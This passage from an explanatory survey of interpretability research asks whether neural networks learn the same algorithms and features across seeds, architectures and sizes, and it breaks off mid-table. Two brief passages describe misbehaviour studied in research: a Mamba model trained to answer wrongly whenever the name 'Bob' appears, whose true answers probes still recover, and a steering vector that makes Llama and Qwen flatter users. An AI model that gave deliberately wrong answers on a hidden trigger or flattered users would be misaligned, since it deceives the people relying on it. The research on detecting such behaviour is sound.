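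Zhong and colleagues then reduced the fixed-attention model to one circle at a time. The pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the resulting scores, and the clock formula for about 75%. With one circle, the model got 33% of sums right, and its errors fell at particular values of a − b. Those values differ from circle to circle, so combining circles corrects errors, and with three circles the model got 91% right.

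To find out what determines which algorithm a network learns, the researchers trained many networks with attention set at different points between fixed and ordinary. Networks tended to learn the pizza algorithm when attention was close to fixed and the clock algorithm when it was closer to ordinary, with a fairly sharp boundary. Wider networks needed more attention to learn the clock. The proposed explanation is that extra width increases the capacity of the ordinary neurons more than that of attention.

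The clock and the pizza do not account for every network. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers placed the numbers on clean circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left largely unexplained. They also confirmed, by listing the outputs for every input, that the neurons double the angle, but did not work out how. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains the doubling as a form of numerical integration.

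### The reply

*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) argues that a change in attention does not switch a network's algorithm. Such a switch would mean that universality fails on one of the simplest tasks anyone has studied.

Their argument starts from the neurons in the first layer after attention. Before its nonlinearity, each one computes approximately

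cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ)

where φ and ψ are fixed offsets that the neuron has learned. If every neuron has φ = ψ, then the whole group depends on only two numbers, cos(wa) + cos(wb) and sin(wa) + sin(wb). These are the coordinates of the pizza's midpoint, doubled, so the activations form a disc. If φ and ψ vary separately, the group depends on all four cosines and sines, and the activations form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one angle for each input. In neither case has the network already computed cos(w(a + b)), so a true clock can't occur at this point.

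Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the two models that had been used as examples of the clock and pizza algorithms. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation within a group of neurons. The activations formed a disc, the shape associated with the pizza algorithm, even in the model thought to use the clock algorithm.

The researchers also trained hundreds of new networks and recorded which pair of inputs activated each neuron most. For a neuron with φ = ψ, this pair has a = b. Neurons from both kinds of transformer clustered near a = b. On a measure of distance between distributions, the two kinds were about 0.03 apart, and each was between 0.17 and 0.20 from a network without attention that received its inputs side by side. That network formed a torus. Adding the two inputs' coordinates flattens a torus into a disc, so the researchers conclude that all these architectures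 use one class of shapes and that the supposed counterexample to universality is not one.

The re-examination of the original clock model is the strongest part of the reply. It's hard to argue that attention has already combined the angles if the next layer still receives a disc. But the two kinds of transformer still differ. According to the reply's appendix, a few neurons in the ordinary transformers carry a term in a + b, so attention does some multiplying. The nudging test also separates the two kinds by 0.78, a gap described there as very strong, although some networks overlap.

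"One class of shapes" is also a loose standard, because flattening a torus into a disc discards information. The disc merges the points for 5 + 4 and 4 + 5, which are separate on the torus, and squeezes near-opposite pairs together at the centre. So architecture still changes the representation from a disc to a torus, even if it does not produce a clock.

Researchers agree more about the algorithm as a whole. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes both kinds of transformer as using an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets you identify a number from 0 to 14 by its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. If they are 2 and 3, the number must be 8. Similarly, each circle in one of these networks narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced candidates,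 and several circles together leave only one. For example, neurons on a circle that goes round 15 times in 59 steps respond to roughly every fourth number.

Both sides therefore accept that the networks place numbers on several circles, get a rough answer from each and combine the results. They disagree about how an ordinary transformer gets the rough answer from a single circle. The new evidence favours a disc with a little multiplication mixed in. Perhaps these transformers could use the pure clock algorithm but seldom do.

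The finer level of description still matters to anyone who intervenes on a network. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles, the fixed-attention model's accuracy fell to zero at certain values of a − b, while the ordinary model's accuracy did not depend on a − b. Knowing only that both models use the same class of shapes is therefore not enough to predict which sums a damaged model will get wrong.

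### Two explanations of the same networks

In a similar dispute, two teams gave different explanations of the same kind of network. The network receives two permutations, or reorderings, of five objects and outputs the one permutation that has the same effect as doing both in turn. There are 120 such permutations, and together they form the group S5.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the idea of adding by rotation. A rotation can be written as a matrix (a square table of numbers), and multiplying two such matrices adds their angles. Permutations can also be written as matrices, and multiplying them does one permutation after the other. Mathematicians call the ways of doing this that can't be split into smaller ones irreducible representations. S5 has seven, with matrices of 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6 rows, as *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani,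 Edelman and colleagues, 2023) explains. On this account, every network learns matrices from some of the seven and multiplies them, so the family of solutions is universal, but which ones a network learns varies from run to run.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) described a different mechanism in one-layer networks trained on S5 and S6. They found that the networks divide the permutations into cosets, which are equal-sized sets based on a smaller group inside the larger one. For example, the 120 permutations of five objects can be divided into five cosets of 24, according to where they put the first object.

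The two accounts overlap. Every permutation consists of either an even or an odd number of swaps. The simplest non-trivial representation assigns 1 to even permutations and −1 to odd ones, so combining two odd permutations gives −1 times −1, which is 1. In terms of cosets, the 60 even permutations form one coset and the 60 odd ones form the other, and combining two odd permutations gives an even one. A neuron that outputs 1 for even permutations and −1 for odd ones fits both descriptions equally well.

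Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, reconciled the accounts by matching representations to cosets. For one of the four-row representations, they identified a set of five vectors, one for each place that the first object can end up. A network that uses these vectors is both using a representation and sorting permutations into cosets. Researchers still have to test whether it multiplies the matrices or only checks which cosets the inputs belong to.

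The identifiability problem described earlier arises here even in unusually good conditions. S5 has only 14,400 pairs of permutations, so researchers can run every input, and mathematicians have studied the group thoroughly. Competent teams still published different mechanisms. Stander and colleagues advise researchers to treat any proposed mechanism as a theory until they have tested it rigorously, and note that work on real language models has none of these advantages.

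### What changes with the seed alone

All these networks are tiny. For language models, the least demanding test of universality is to train the same architecture on the same data and change only the random seed. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) ran this test on five versions of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*.

For each neuron in one version, the researchers searched all the neurons of another for the one whose activations correlated best with it over 100 million tokens. With tens of thousands of candidates, some will correlate fairly well by chance, so they repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer to get a baseline. They called a neuron universal if its best correlation, averaged over the other four versions, was more than 0.5 above the baseline.

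In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified as universal, or a little over 1%. The share was about the same in a small Pythia model and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. A neuron with a good match in one version usually had one in the others too. Universal neurons were usually inactive but occasionally very active, as one would expect of a neuron that detects one specific thing. Examples include neurons that respond to a single letter, to a comma just before the current token, or to medical text.

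The share of neurons that count as universal depends heavily on the threshold. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison for GPT-2 small with 5 million tokens at three points in training. At the last point, 11.3% of neurons were universal at a threshold of 0.4, 5.7% at 0.5 and 2.4% at 0.6. At every threshold, the share rose slightly during training, and more than 80% of neurons that were universal at one point were still universal at the next.

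Nandan and colleagues also switched neurons off. Removing the universal ones changed the model's predictions substantially, while removing all the others reportedly changed them very little. If "all the others" means the remaining 94% of neurons, the result is very surprising and needs to be replicated before anyone concludes that 6% of the neurons account for most of the model's predictions. Much of the change came from removing universal neurons in the first layer, where they mattered far more than in other layers.

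Even at the loosest threshold, nearly nine in ten neurons have no close counterpart in a model that differs only by its seed. This suggests that a neuron-by-neuron catalogue of one model mostly wouldn't apply to another. It is much weaker evidence that the models compute different things, because two models may represent the same features along different combinations of neurons, as with the image networks that divided faces among five neurons or six. A search for matching pairs can't detect that. The models also have similar losses but not equal outputs, so some of the internal differences may accompany real differences in behaviour.

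### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) turned to Picbreeder for an example of networks with the same outputs but strikingly different internals. On this website, people bred pictures, each produced by a small network that takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour. Visitors picked their favourites from 15 pictures, and a program made altered copies of those pictures' networks for the next round. The search was open-ended, with no target picture, and one lineage eventually produced a picture of a skull.

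Kumar and colleagues took the skull network's layout, gave it new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same picture. The two networks' outputs look identical. Because the inputs are pixel positions, a researcher can display the complete behaviour of any neuron as an image. In the original Picbreeder network, these images are simple and mostly symmetrical, and separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes and the mouth. In the trained network, the images are patchy and irregular, with no left-right symmetry until the final output.

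The researchers also varied one weight at a time. Changing some weights in the Picbreeder network opened the mouth or closed an eye while leaving a recognisable skull, whereas changing any of the weights they tried in the trained network distorted the picture meaninglessly.

They call the patchwork a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles a single regularity, such as symmetry, with separate machinery in different places, and entangled because changing one thing also disturbs unrelated things. They hypothesize that ordinary training towards a fixed target tends to produce such representations, even when performance is perfect. The order of learning may be one reason. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical long before they looked like a face, so later features built on the symmetry, while gradient descent fitted the finished picture from the start.

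How a network computes its outputs matters because two networks with identical outputs can behave differently after the same further training. For example, two networks can both compute |x|. One adds ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) and multiplies the sum by a single weight, and the other gives each term its own weight. With every weight at 1, their outputs are the same for all inputs. Training those weights to halve the output, using only positive inputs, also halves the first network's output for negative inputs but leaves the second's unchanged.

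Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this kind of difference on Picbreeder pictures. They repeatedly trained networks on one region of a picture, first towards a variation such as an open mouth and then back to the original, and measured the damage to the rest of the picture. After 30 rounds the Picbreeder skull was nearly intact, while the ordinary network's skull had visibly decayed. The Picbreeder networks forgot less on all four variations that suited their structure. When the variation was an X painted on one side of the skull, all the networks forgot badly.

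Each of the four suitable variations came from changing a single weight in a Picbreeder network. For the open mouth, the researchers therefore checked whether those networks did well only because the target was easy for them to reach. The weight that had generated the variation was not among those that changed most in training, and the advantage also held for two new targets made with an image-editing program. Adding spare neurons to the Picbreeder networks made them forget more in every task.

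### Objections about scale and task

A single picture is a poor stand-in for what a language model learns. The skull network is trained on every pixel it has to draw, so nothing in its training rewards learning symmetry. A language model has to handle text that wasn't in its training data, and it has far fewer weights than training tokens. Both conditions should favour reusing one mechanism in many places. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data might unify a fractured representation, but they argue that data will always be scarce at the frontiers of knowledge, where new ideas matter most.

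Their evidence from language models is thin. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests that it used a separate mechanism for each. GPT-4 got both right. That could mean that it had a unified mechanism for arithmetic, or that it had more separate mechanisms covering more cases, and behaviour alone can't distinguish the two.

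Studies of transformers' internals give the optimists some support. *Transformers learn factored representations* reports that small transformers trained on data from several independent sources kept a separate representation for each source, even when they had enough dimensions to store every combination. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) examined how Gemma 2 models solve puzzles that require an unstated intermediate step. The 27-billion-weight model had a clear mechanism for finding the intermediate item, while the 2-billion-weight model had a weak, noisy version. This difference is consistent with the scale objection, though it is one comparison on one type of puzzle.

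Gradient descent may not be the cause either. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the Picbreeder network's sparse wiring, retrained the other weights and got partly symmetrical neurons. Removing neurons that duplicated others gave similar results, but only at certain depths. Three standard ways of shrinking a network to the same size did not give these results.

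In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) changed the training objective but not the architecture, adding a penalty for activations that are hard for a second network to compress. A network trained this way drew almost the same butterfly as an ordinary one, but its neurons were visibly more regular. On division modulo 97, a transformer trained with the penalty learned the general rule in about a twelfth of the usual number of steps. So the patchwork is common after ordinary training on these tasks, but avoidable. Nobody has yet measured how common it is in large language models.

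### What equal outputs allow one to infer

If two networks give equal outputs, either can replace the other on the inputs compared, and both must contain enough information to produce those outputs. Any further conclusion depends on what "equal" means. The modular addition networks choose the same answers but give them different scores, and those scores were the first clue to the networks' internal computations. Comparing full output probabilities can therefore reveal differences that comparing accuracy misses.

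Two networks can produce the same output for every input and still compute it differently. The two skull networks produce identical images, yet they respond differently to a changed weight or to further training. Networks that look different inside can also use the same algorithm, as the re-examined clock model shows. Before applying an explanation of one network to another with the same outputs, a researcher should repeat at least one of the interventions that supported it and check that the second network responds the same way.

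## Whether findings carry over to other architectures and sizes

Researchers who repeat an interpretability study on a new model can test whether the study's method, finding and explanation carry over. The method carries over if a tool such as a probe or a sparse autoencoder still gives useful results. The finding carries over if the new model has the same feature or circuit, and the explanation carries over if it is there for the same reason.

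An interpretability method can work on networks of different architectures and sizes without producing the same finding in each. Even when two networks show the same finding, different mechanisms may be causing it.

### Transformer tools on recurrent networks

In the early 2020s, nearly all interpretability tools for language models came from work on transformers. When the recurrent language models Mamba and RWKV began to match transformers of equal size, it was unclear whether researchers would need new tools to interpret them. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three existing tools on these models in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*

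The first was steering. They averaged a model's activations over answers that showed some behaviour, subtracted the average over answers that didn't, and added the difference to the residual stream while the model answered questions. This changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights, and by at most 0.2 in a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. They could also steer a model through its recurrent state. A vector made by contrasting "Use French" with "Write in English" got RWKV to tell a story about dogs in French.

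The second tool was the tuned lens, a small linear map for each layer that converts the layer's activations into a prediction of the next token. In Mamba and RWKV, these predictions improved steadily with depth, as they do in transformers.

For the third, the researchers trained Mamba to give wrong answers whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob". They then trained probes on easy questions that mentioned "Alice" instead. On hard questions about Bob, the probes still identified the correct answer, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

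These results show only that the tools carry over. Paulo and colleagues had to fit each steering vector, lens and probe separately to each model, so the tools' success is not evidence that the models share any features. Their success is also not very surprising, because most of these methods work on the residual stream, which Mamba and RWKV also have. A tool that works on the residual stream can still miss a lot, since some information is much easier to recover from the recurrent state, as Wang and Reid's experiments on Mamba-2 showed.

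Mixture-of-experts models cause a different problem. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, points out that patching an activation in one layer can change which experts the routers select in later layers. Suppose two experts have router scores of 2.1 and 2.0, and only the higher-scoring one runs. A patch that shifts the scores slightly can swap the experts and greatly change the output, even if the patched activation has little direct effect on it. Researchers could hold the router's selections fixed during the patch, but then their account of the model would leave out how routing responds to the patch.

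### How an induction head works

The best-studied candidate for a finding that carries over is the induction head. It is an attention head that continues a sequence by copying from earlier in the text: after "A B … A", it predicts "B". Suppose the text is "Zora Quill opened the door. Zora", and each word is one token. A transformer can predict "Quill" in three steps:

1. At "Quill", a head in an early layer attends to the previous token and writes into the residual stream that this token was "Zora".
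2. At the second "Zora", an induction head in a later layer looks for a position that carries this note, and finds "Quill".
3. The induction head copies "Quill" to the end of the text and raises its logit.

The circuit needs two layers because the second head reads what the first one wrote. It doesn't depend on the model having seen the name before, so it works for any pair of tokens. Olsson and colleagues described these heads in 2022. They found that the heads form during training in transformers with at least two layers, according to *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025). When the heads form, the loss drops noticeably and the model suddenly gets better at using earlier text.

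Training produces this circuit because copying lowers the loss. For example, copying might raise the probability a model gives "Quill" from 1 in 10,000 to one half, which would cut the loss from 9.2 to 0.7. Text is full of repeated names and phrases, so copying helps language models of any architecture. We should therefore expect Mamba to learn some form of recall, although it has no attention heads.

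### Recall in Mamba

A Mamba layer combines information from different tokens in two steps. A short convolution takes a weighted sum over the current token and the three before it. The result then enters the recurrent state, which carries information over longer distances.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, traced recall in a Mamba model with 130 million weights by changing one token at a time and patching the affected activations. One state, in layer 17 of 24, mattered most. Given a sequence such as "A B C … A", the convolution brings A and B together at C, one token later than one might expect, and writes both into the state. At the second A, the model uses the state to retrieve B. Wang, Ge and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers use the same algorithm, and that the main difference is this "off-by-one" delay, which they can't explain.

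*Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (Arora, Rathi and colleagues, 2025) compared seven architectures by training small models on artificial recall tasks. Given the sequence "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", the model has to output 3. The first C is the key, 3 is its value, and the last C is the query.

The researchers replaced the key with another token, which usually made the models fail. They then restored the original activations at a single position between the first and second layers. If restoring them at the value's position recovers the correct answer, the first layer must have stored the key there, which is the first step of induction. If restoring them at the query's position recovers it, the first layer must already have retrieved the answer. The table gives the probability of the correct answer for four architectures, at the largest size and with 32 pairs in each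 sequence. Based alternates short convolutions with a form of attention that takes less compute, and DeltaNet is another recurrent design.

| Architecture | Intact | Key replaced | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100% | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Based | 99% | 7% | 99% | 7% |
| Mamba | 90% | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| DeltaNet | 85% | 1% | 1% | 85% |

Arora and colleagues found the two steps of induction inside Mamba's first layer, although the table alone suggests that Mamba doesn't use induction. In nine of the ten Mamba models that could do the task, the convolution moved information about the key to the token just after the value. Wang, Ge and colleagues saw the same delay in a model trained on ordinary text, which makes both results more convincing. Arora and colleagues therefore count Mamba as performing induction, under a definition that requires only that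 a model first store the association and then look it up.

Mamba and the transformer use the same algorithm but implement it in different parts. A researcher who knew the transformer circuit could predict that Mamba would store pairs before retrieving them, but would look for the stored pairs in the wrong part of the model.

Arora and colleagues also tested why the steps end up where they do, so theirs is one of the few studies that bear on the third kind of transfer. When they removed Mamba's convolution, or shortened it to cover only the current token, Mamba could not learn the task. They then tried a second task, using sequences from an artificial grammar in which a key and its value can be several tokens apart. An English equivalent is "John had chicken and Mary had pork. The chicken was eaten by", where the answer is "John".

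On this task Mamba did learn without its convolution, and gave the right answer a probability of 93%. It used two layers, storing the key at the value's position as a transformer does. Mamba can therefore learn the transformer's version of the circuit, but usually has an easier way to solve the task. This supports the explanation from training incentives, in which the task requires both steps and the architecture affects which parts carry them out. But the evidence comes from tiny models on artificial data, and other recurrent designs such as H3 never learned the first task properly.

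### Whether Mamba and transformers share features

Wang, Ge and colleagues also compared features by training sparse autoencoders on every layer of their Mamba model and of a Pythia transformer with 160 million weights. Both models were trained on the same text, the Pile, and split it into the same tokens, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of architecture. For each Pythia feature, the researchers looked for the Mamba feature whose activations correlated best with it over a million tokens.

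Two other comparisons give this result a scale:

| Second set of features | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| A new autoencoder on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
| A Pythia model with another seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba | 0.74 |

Most of the mismatch comes from the autoencoder, since a second autoencoder trained on the same model finds somewhat different features. A new seed lowered the average similarity by 0.05, and a new architecture lowered it by another 0.02. Matching features also sat at similar relative depths, so a feature from layer 5 of Pythia's 12 usually matched one around layer 10 of Mamba's 24. Individual neurons in the two models showed almost no correspondence.

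The drop of 0.02 may be slightly too small. Mamba has twice as many layers, and each had an autoencoder with 24,576 features, so every Pythia feature had twice as many candidates to match. The features with the closest matches were also mostly simple ones, such as a single word or punctuation mark. More complex features tended to have correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, both between seeds and with Mamba.

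Later studies disagree about how far this holds. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) reports that Mamba and Pythia features align almost completely, except for those related to document structure and formatting. It infers that circuit analysis and steering will probably work on state-space models too. But its dictionary had 32,768 features for Pythia and only 12,288 for Mamba, so each Mamba feature had many possible matches. The study lists this as its main limitation.

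By contrast, *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) found that only 5% of features could transfer between Mamba and a transformer. Activation similarity was high, at 0.78, but functional similarity was only 0.23. These results may be compatible with the earlier ones, because two features can respond to the same words while the rest of each network uses them differently, as Olah and colleagues warned with their example of fur and dogs. The high correlations are good evidence that both architectures detect many of the same properties of text, but they only weakly support the claim that both use those properties in the same way.

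### Twelve combinations of task and model

Models can differ greatly even if they are all transformers. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, studied four tasks in three models that each use about a billion weights per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are dense, meaning that they use every weight to process every token. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion weights in total.

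The tasks were the names task, completing a phrase such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, continuing a series such as the days of the week, and recalling which of two people lives in which city. Xu chose heads by where they attend, switched off each group by replacing its outputs with averages, and measured the change in accuracy. For comparison, Xu also switched off random heads from the same layers, usually in ten draws. The table shows the main result for each combination, in percentage points of accuracy.

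| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Previous-token heads, −82 | Heads attending to the repeated name, −32 | Heads attending to the other name, −18 |
| Later year | Heads attending to the start year, −69 | No large effect | Previous-token heads, −6 |
| Next in series | Heads picked for the series task, −38 | Heads picked for the series task, −81 | Previous-token heads, −58 |
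| Who lives where | Filtered set of heads, −16 | Previous-token heads, −32 | Previous-token heads, −38 |

The models differed most clearly on the names task. All three preferred the right name to the wrong one on more than 99% of prompts, but removing the previous-token heads nearly destroyed Pythia's performance and raised accuracy by 6 points in OLMo and 26 in OLMoE. General damage can't explain Pythia's drop, because the same removal didn't affect its accuracy with years.

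Xu sorts the outcomes into five categories:

- Primary cause: removing the heads does more damage than removing any other group, and at least three times as much as removing random heads.
- Secondary cause: removing them does clear damage, but another group matters more.
- Correlate: the heads attend where one would expect, but the model doesn't depend on them.
- Interferer: removing them improves performance.
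- Null: removing them has about the same effect as removing random heads.

The interfering heads show why it is risky to infer what a head does from its attention. In Pythia, Xu chose five heads that attended to the city in question, and removing them raised accuracy from 49% to 86%. Four of the five attended mainly to the first token of the text, as heads in these models often do, and their output had apparently been interfering with the correct answer. Filtering out such heads revealed a group that did help Pythia, but in OLMo the same filter removed the heads that mattered.

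Accuracy can also hide an effect. When Xu removed the heads in OLMoE that attend to the repeated name, the model's accuracy on the names task hardly changed, but the right name went from about 52 times as likely as the wrong one to only 2.6 times.

Xu concludes that the procedure carries over to each model but the circuit doesn't, and that no two of the 12 combinations have the same main cause with a comparable effect. The second claim is questionable, because previous-token heads were the main cause on the cities task in both OLMo and OLMoE, with effects of −32 and −38. The effect of −81 on OLMo's series task is also less specific to the chosen heads than it looks, since removing random heads from the same layer caused an average drop of 58 points.

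Each model was trained only once, so we can't tell how much of the variation comes from architecture, training text or seed. Comparisons with the original names circuit are also risky. In Xu's tests, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on just 57% of prompts, whereas Wang, Variengien and colleagues found that the same model made the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The prompts or the measurement must differ in some important way.

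Previous-token heads ranked first on three of OLMoE's four tasks. Xu suggests this may be because a model that spreads its computation over experts needs a stable way of tracking position. The evidence for this as a general hypothesis about mixture-of-experts models is thin. On the years task, the previous-token heads ranked only about one point above the next group. On the cities task, they also ranked first in OLMo, which is dense, and on the series task, removing them lowered Pythia's score by 28 points. Xu suggests testing other mixture-of-experts models, such as Mixtral and DBRX.

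### The same concepts in different layers

*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) separates the question into parts. The study compares two dense transformers trained on code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, on 58 Python and 57 Rust programming concepts. One example is the "for" loop, which repeats an instruction for every item in a list.

For each concept, Wilam wrote 50 prompts that used it and 50 in which its keyword appeared somewhere irrelevant, such as in a comment. The concept's set consisted of the neurons that were active on all 50 prompts that used it. Wilam then calculated the share of this set that did not also respond to the keyword alone. If 200 neurons respond to every real loop and 150 of them also respond to the word "for" in a comment, the share is 0.25.

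Largely the same concepts had neurons of their own in Qwen and DeepSeek. The correlation between the two models' concept rankings was 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust, where 1 would mean the same order. In both languages, the share of these neurons was highest around layers 17 to 19 of Qwen's 28, but at layers 6 and 7 of DeepSeek's 32. For six Python keywords, Qwen had a burst of active neurons in layers 2 and 3, while DeepSeek had almost none until layers 10 to 12.

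A list of the concepts that Qwen or DeepSeek represents well is a reasonable guide to the other model, but a probe fixed at Qwen's best layer would be at the wrong layer in DeepSeek.

The findings about "where" and "how" are less secure than the agreement on "what". In both models, Wilam counts a neuron as active if its activation exceeds 0.5 in magnitude. If DeepSeek's activations are smaller in early layers, fewer neurons will pass this threshold, and the peak at layers 6 and 7 may be based on only a few. Ablations supported the method in Qwen on Python, where four concepts passed clearly, two were marginal and one failed. Wilam did not run ablations on DeepSeek or on Rust. The study also covers only two models, so it can't show whether a third would follow one of these patterns or have its own.

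Wilam also offers a reason for the agreement: a concept gets more neurons of its own when its keyword is less ambiguous. Rust's stricter syntax makes constructs easier to tell apart, and the share was two to three times as high in Rust as in Python in both models. If this is right, the models agree because they learned the same languages, and the explanation would apply to any model trained on similar code. No one has tested it by changing the syntax in the training data.

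### Crosscoders

Matching features between separately trained autoencoders is awkward because each has its own dictionary. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for two models. Both models process the same text, and the crosscoder converts their activations into a single list of active features. It then reconstructs each model's activations from that list. So every feature has one direction in model A and another in model B, even if the models have different widths.

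The lengths of these directions indicate whose feature it is:

length in A / (length in A + length in B)

A value of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, and 1 means only A does. If the lengths are 3 and 1, the value is 0.75.

Until recently, researchers had mainly used crosscoders to compare a model with a further-trained version of itself. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) used them to compare separately developed models. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a version of Qwen that DeepSeek had trained further.

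Ordinary crosscoders are poor at finding differences between models, because a feature that helps to reconstruct both models lowers the training error more than one that helps with only one. Even among the 500 features most specific to Llama, the Qwen direction was about an eighth as long as the Llama one. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore reserved part of the dictionary for each model and forced the other model's directions there to zero. In a test on artificial data with known answers, this recovered more of the features that only one model had, but it also mislabelled more shared features as exclusive.

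The comparison found a Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, a Llama feature for the idea that America is exceptional, and a GPT-OSS feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Changing these features' activations shifted the models' answers in the expected direction, except that suppressing the Llama feature had no clear effect.

The researchers also tested whether the shared part of the dictionary lines up the two models. They took a steering vector that makes Llama flatter the user, found the shared features closest to it, and combined the corresponding Qwen directions. Adding the result to Qwen's activations made Qwen flatter the user in much the same way. They had found the original vector without the crosscoder, and no single feature in the dictionary was very close to it, so the match is unlikely to be an artefact of how they trained the dictionary.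 This is good evidence that a finding about flattery in one model can be used to find the corresponding direction in another.

"Cross-architecture" has a loose meaning here because all these models are transformers that generate text from left to right, and they differ in details such as width, depth and vocabulary. The result doesn't establish that a crosscoder could align a transformer's residual stream with Mamba's recurrent state.

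### From small models to large ones

Much interpretability research relies on small models being a fair guide to large ones. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tested this within the Pythia family. They traced circuits for four simple tasks in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, at many points over 300 billion tokens of training.

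Most models developed induction heads soon after 2 billion tokens of training, whatever their size. Heads that copy the right name appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, at about the time the models learned the names task. This timing agrees with Trott's results on previous-token heads in the same model family.

Individual heads were much less stable. In the model with 160 million weights, one head started copying names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Late in training, the main head for continuing series lost that role just as a head in another layer took over. Performance stayed level throughout. Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the names task depended on each step of the circuit, and found no sudden changes once the circuit had formed. The final step usually accounted for more than 70% of the relevant effect in every size that could do the task.

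Larger models used more parts for the same task. The correlation between model size and circuit size ranged from 0.6 to 0.9 across tasks. The algorithm also differed slightly between models. The 160-million-parameter model did not use the heads that detect a repeated name, while the larger models did.

This seems at odds with Xu, who found that removing the name-copying heads from Pythia 1B raised accuracy by 7 points. The results may differ partly because the heads were chosen differently. Xu selected heads by attention alone, while Tigges and colleagues kept only those whose removal hurt performance, and also counted a second type of head, which lowers the score of names that have already appeared. In GPT-2 small, heads of this second type worked against the right answer, but in Pythia they helped by suppressing the wrong one.

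The circuits were therefore fairly consistent across sizes within the Pythia family, but all Pythia models share their training text and recipe. The low score Sun and Toneva found between GPT-2 and Pythia suggests that a change of family may matter more than a change of size.

Some abilities can only be studied in large models because small ones lack them. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) examined how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, answers multiple-choice questions. When asked for the letter of the right answer, Chinchilla scored 68%, while a 7-billion-weight model from the same family scored 26%, about as well as guessing.

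The tools worked on Chinchilla, where patching just 32 of the 5,120 attention heads and 13 of the 80 MLP layers recovered most of the model's accuracy on the chosen topics. One group of heads carries information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt. Other heads then attend to the matching letter and copy it to the output. Lieberum and colleagues compressed what these "correct letter" heads compare into three dimensions without loss.

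The researchers guessed that the three dimensions encode an item's position in a list, such as second. If so, the same dimensions should work for other labels. With random letters in place of A, B, C and D, the dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the effect. With the numbers 1 to 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The tools worked on a model hundreds of times the size of GPT-2 small, but the explanation they produced didn't cover even a small change to the prompt.

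Newer work on large models has moved from attention heads to features, as in the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku described earlier. Those graphs are evidence about whether the tool works on large models, but to learn whether a circuit found in a small model also exists in a larger one, researchers need to look for it in both with the same method, as Tigges and colleagues did.

### Models that don't write from left to right

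A masked diffusion language model starts with a text in which some or all tokens are hidden and fills them in over several rounds. Each position can use the tokens after it as well as those before it. Developers often make such a model by further training an ordinary language model to fill in hidden tokens, so researchers can compare the new model with the one whose weights it started from.

Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, did this for two pairs of models with 7 billion weights each: Qwen2.5 and its diffusion version Dream, and LLaMA-2 and its diffusion version DiffuLLaMA. They used the names and years tasks, which can be solved from the earlier text alone, and added two tasks that depend on the whole sequence. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and in infilling,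 it must fill in missing text in the middle.

For each model and task, they kept the 1,000 connections with the largest estimated effects. The table shows roughly how many of these connections the two models in each pair share, calculated from the published overlap. It also shows the average layer, weighted by effect, before and after the change.

| Task | Shared, Qwen and Dream | Average layer | Shared, LLaMA-2 and DiffuLLaMA | Average layer |
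|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 320 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 160 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
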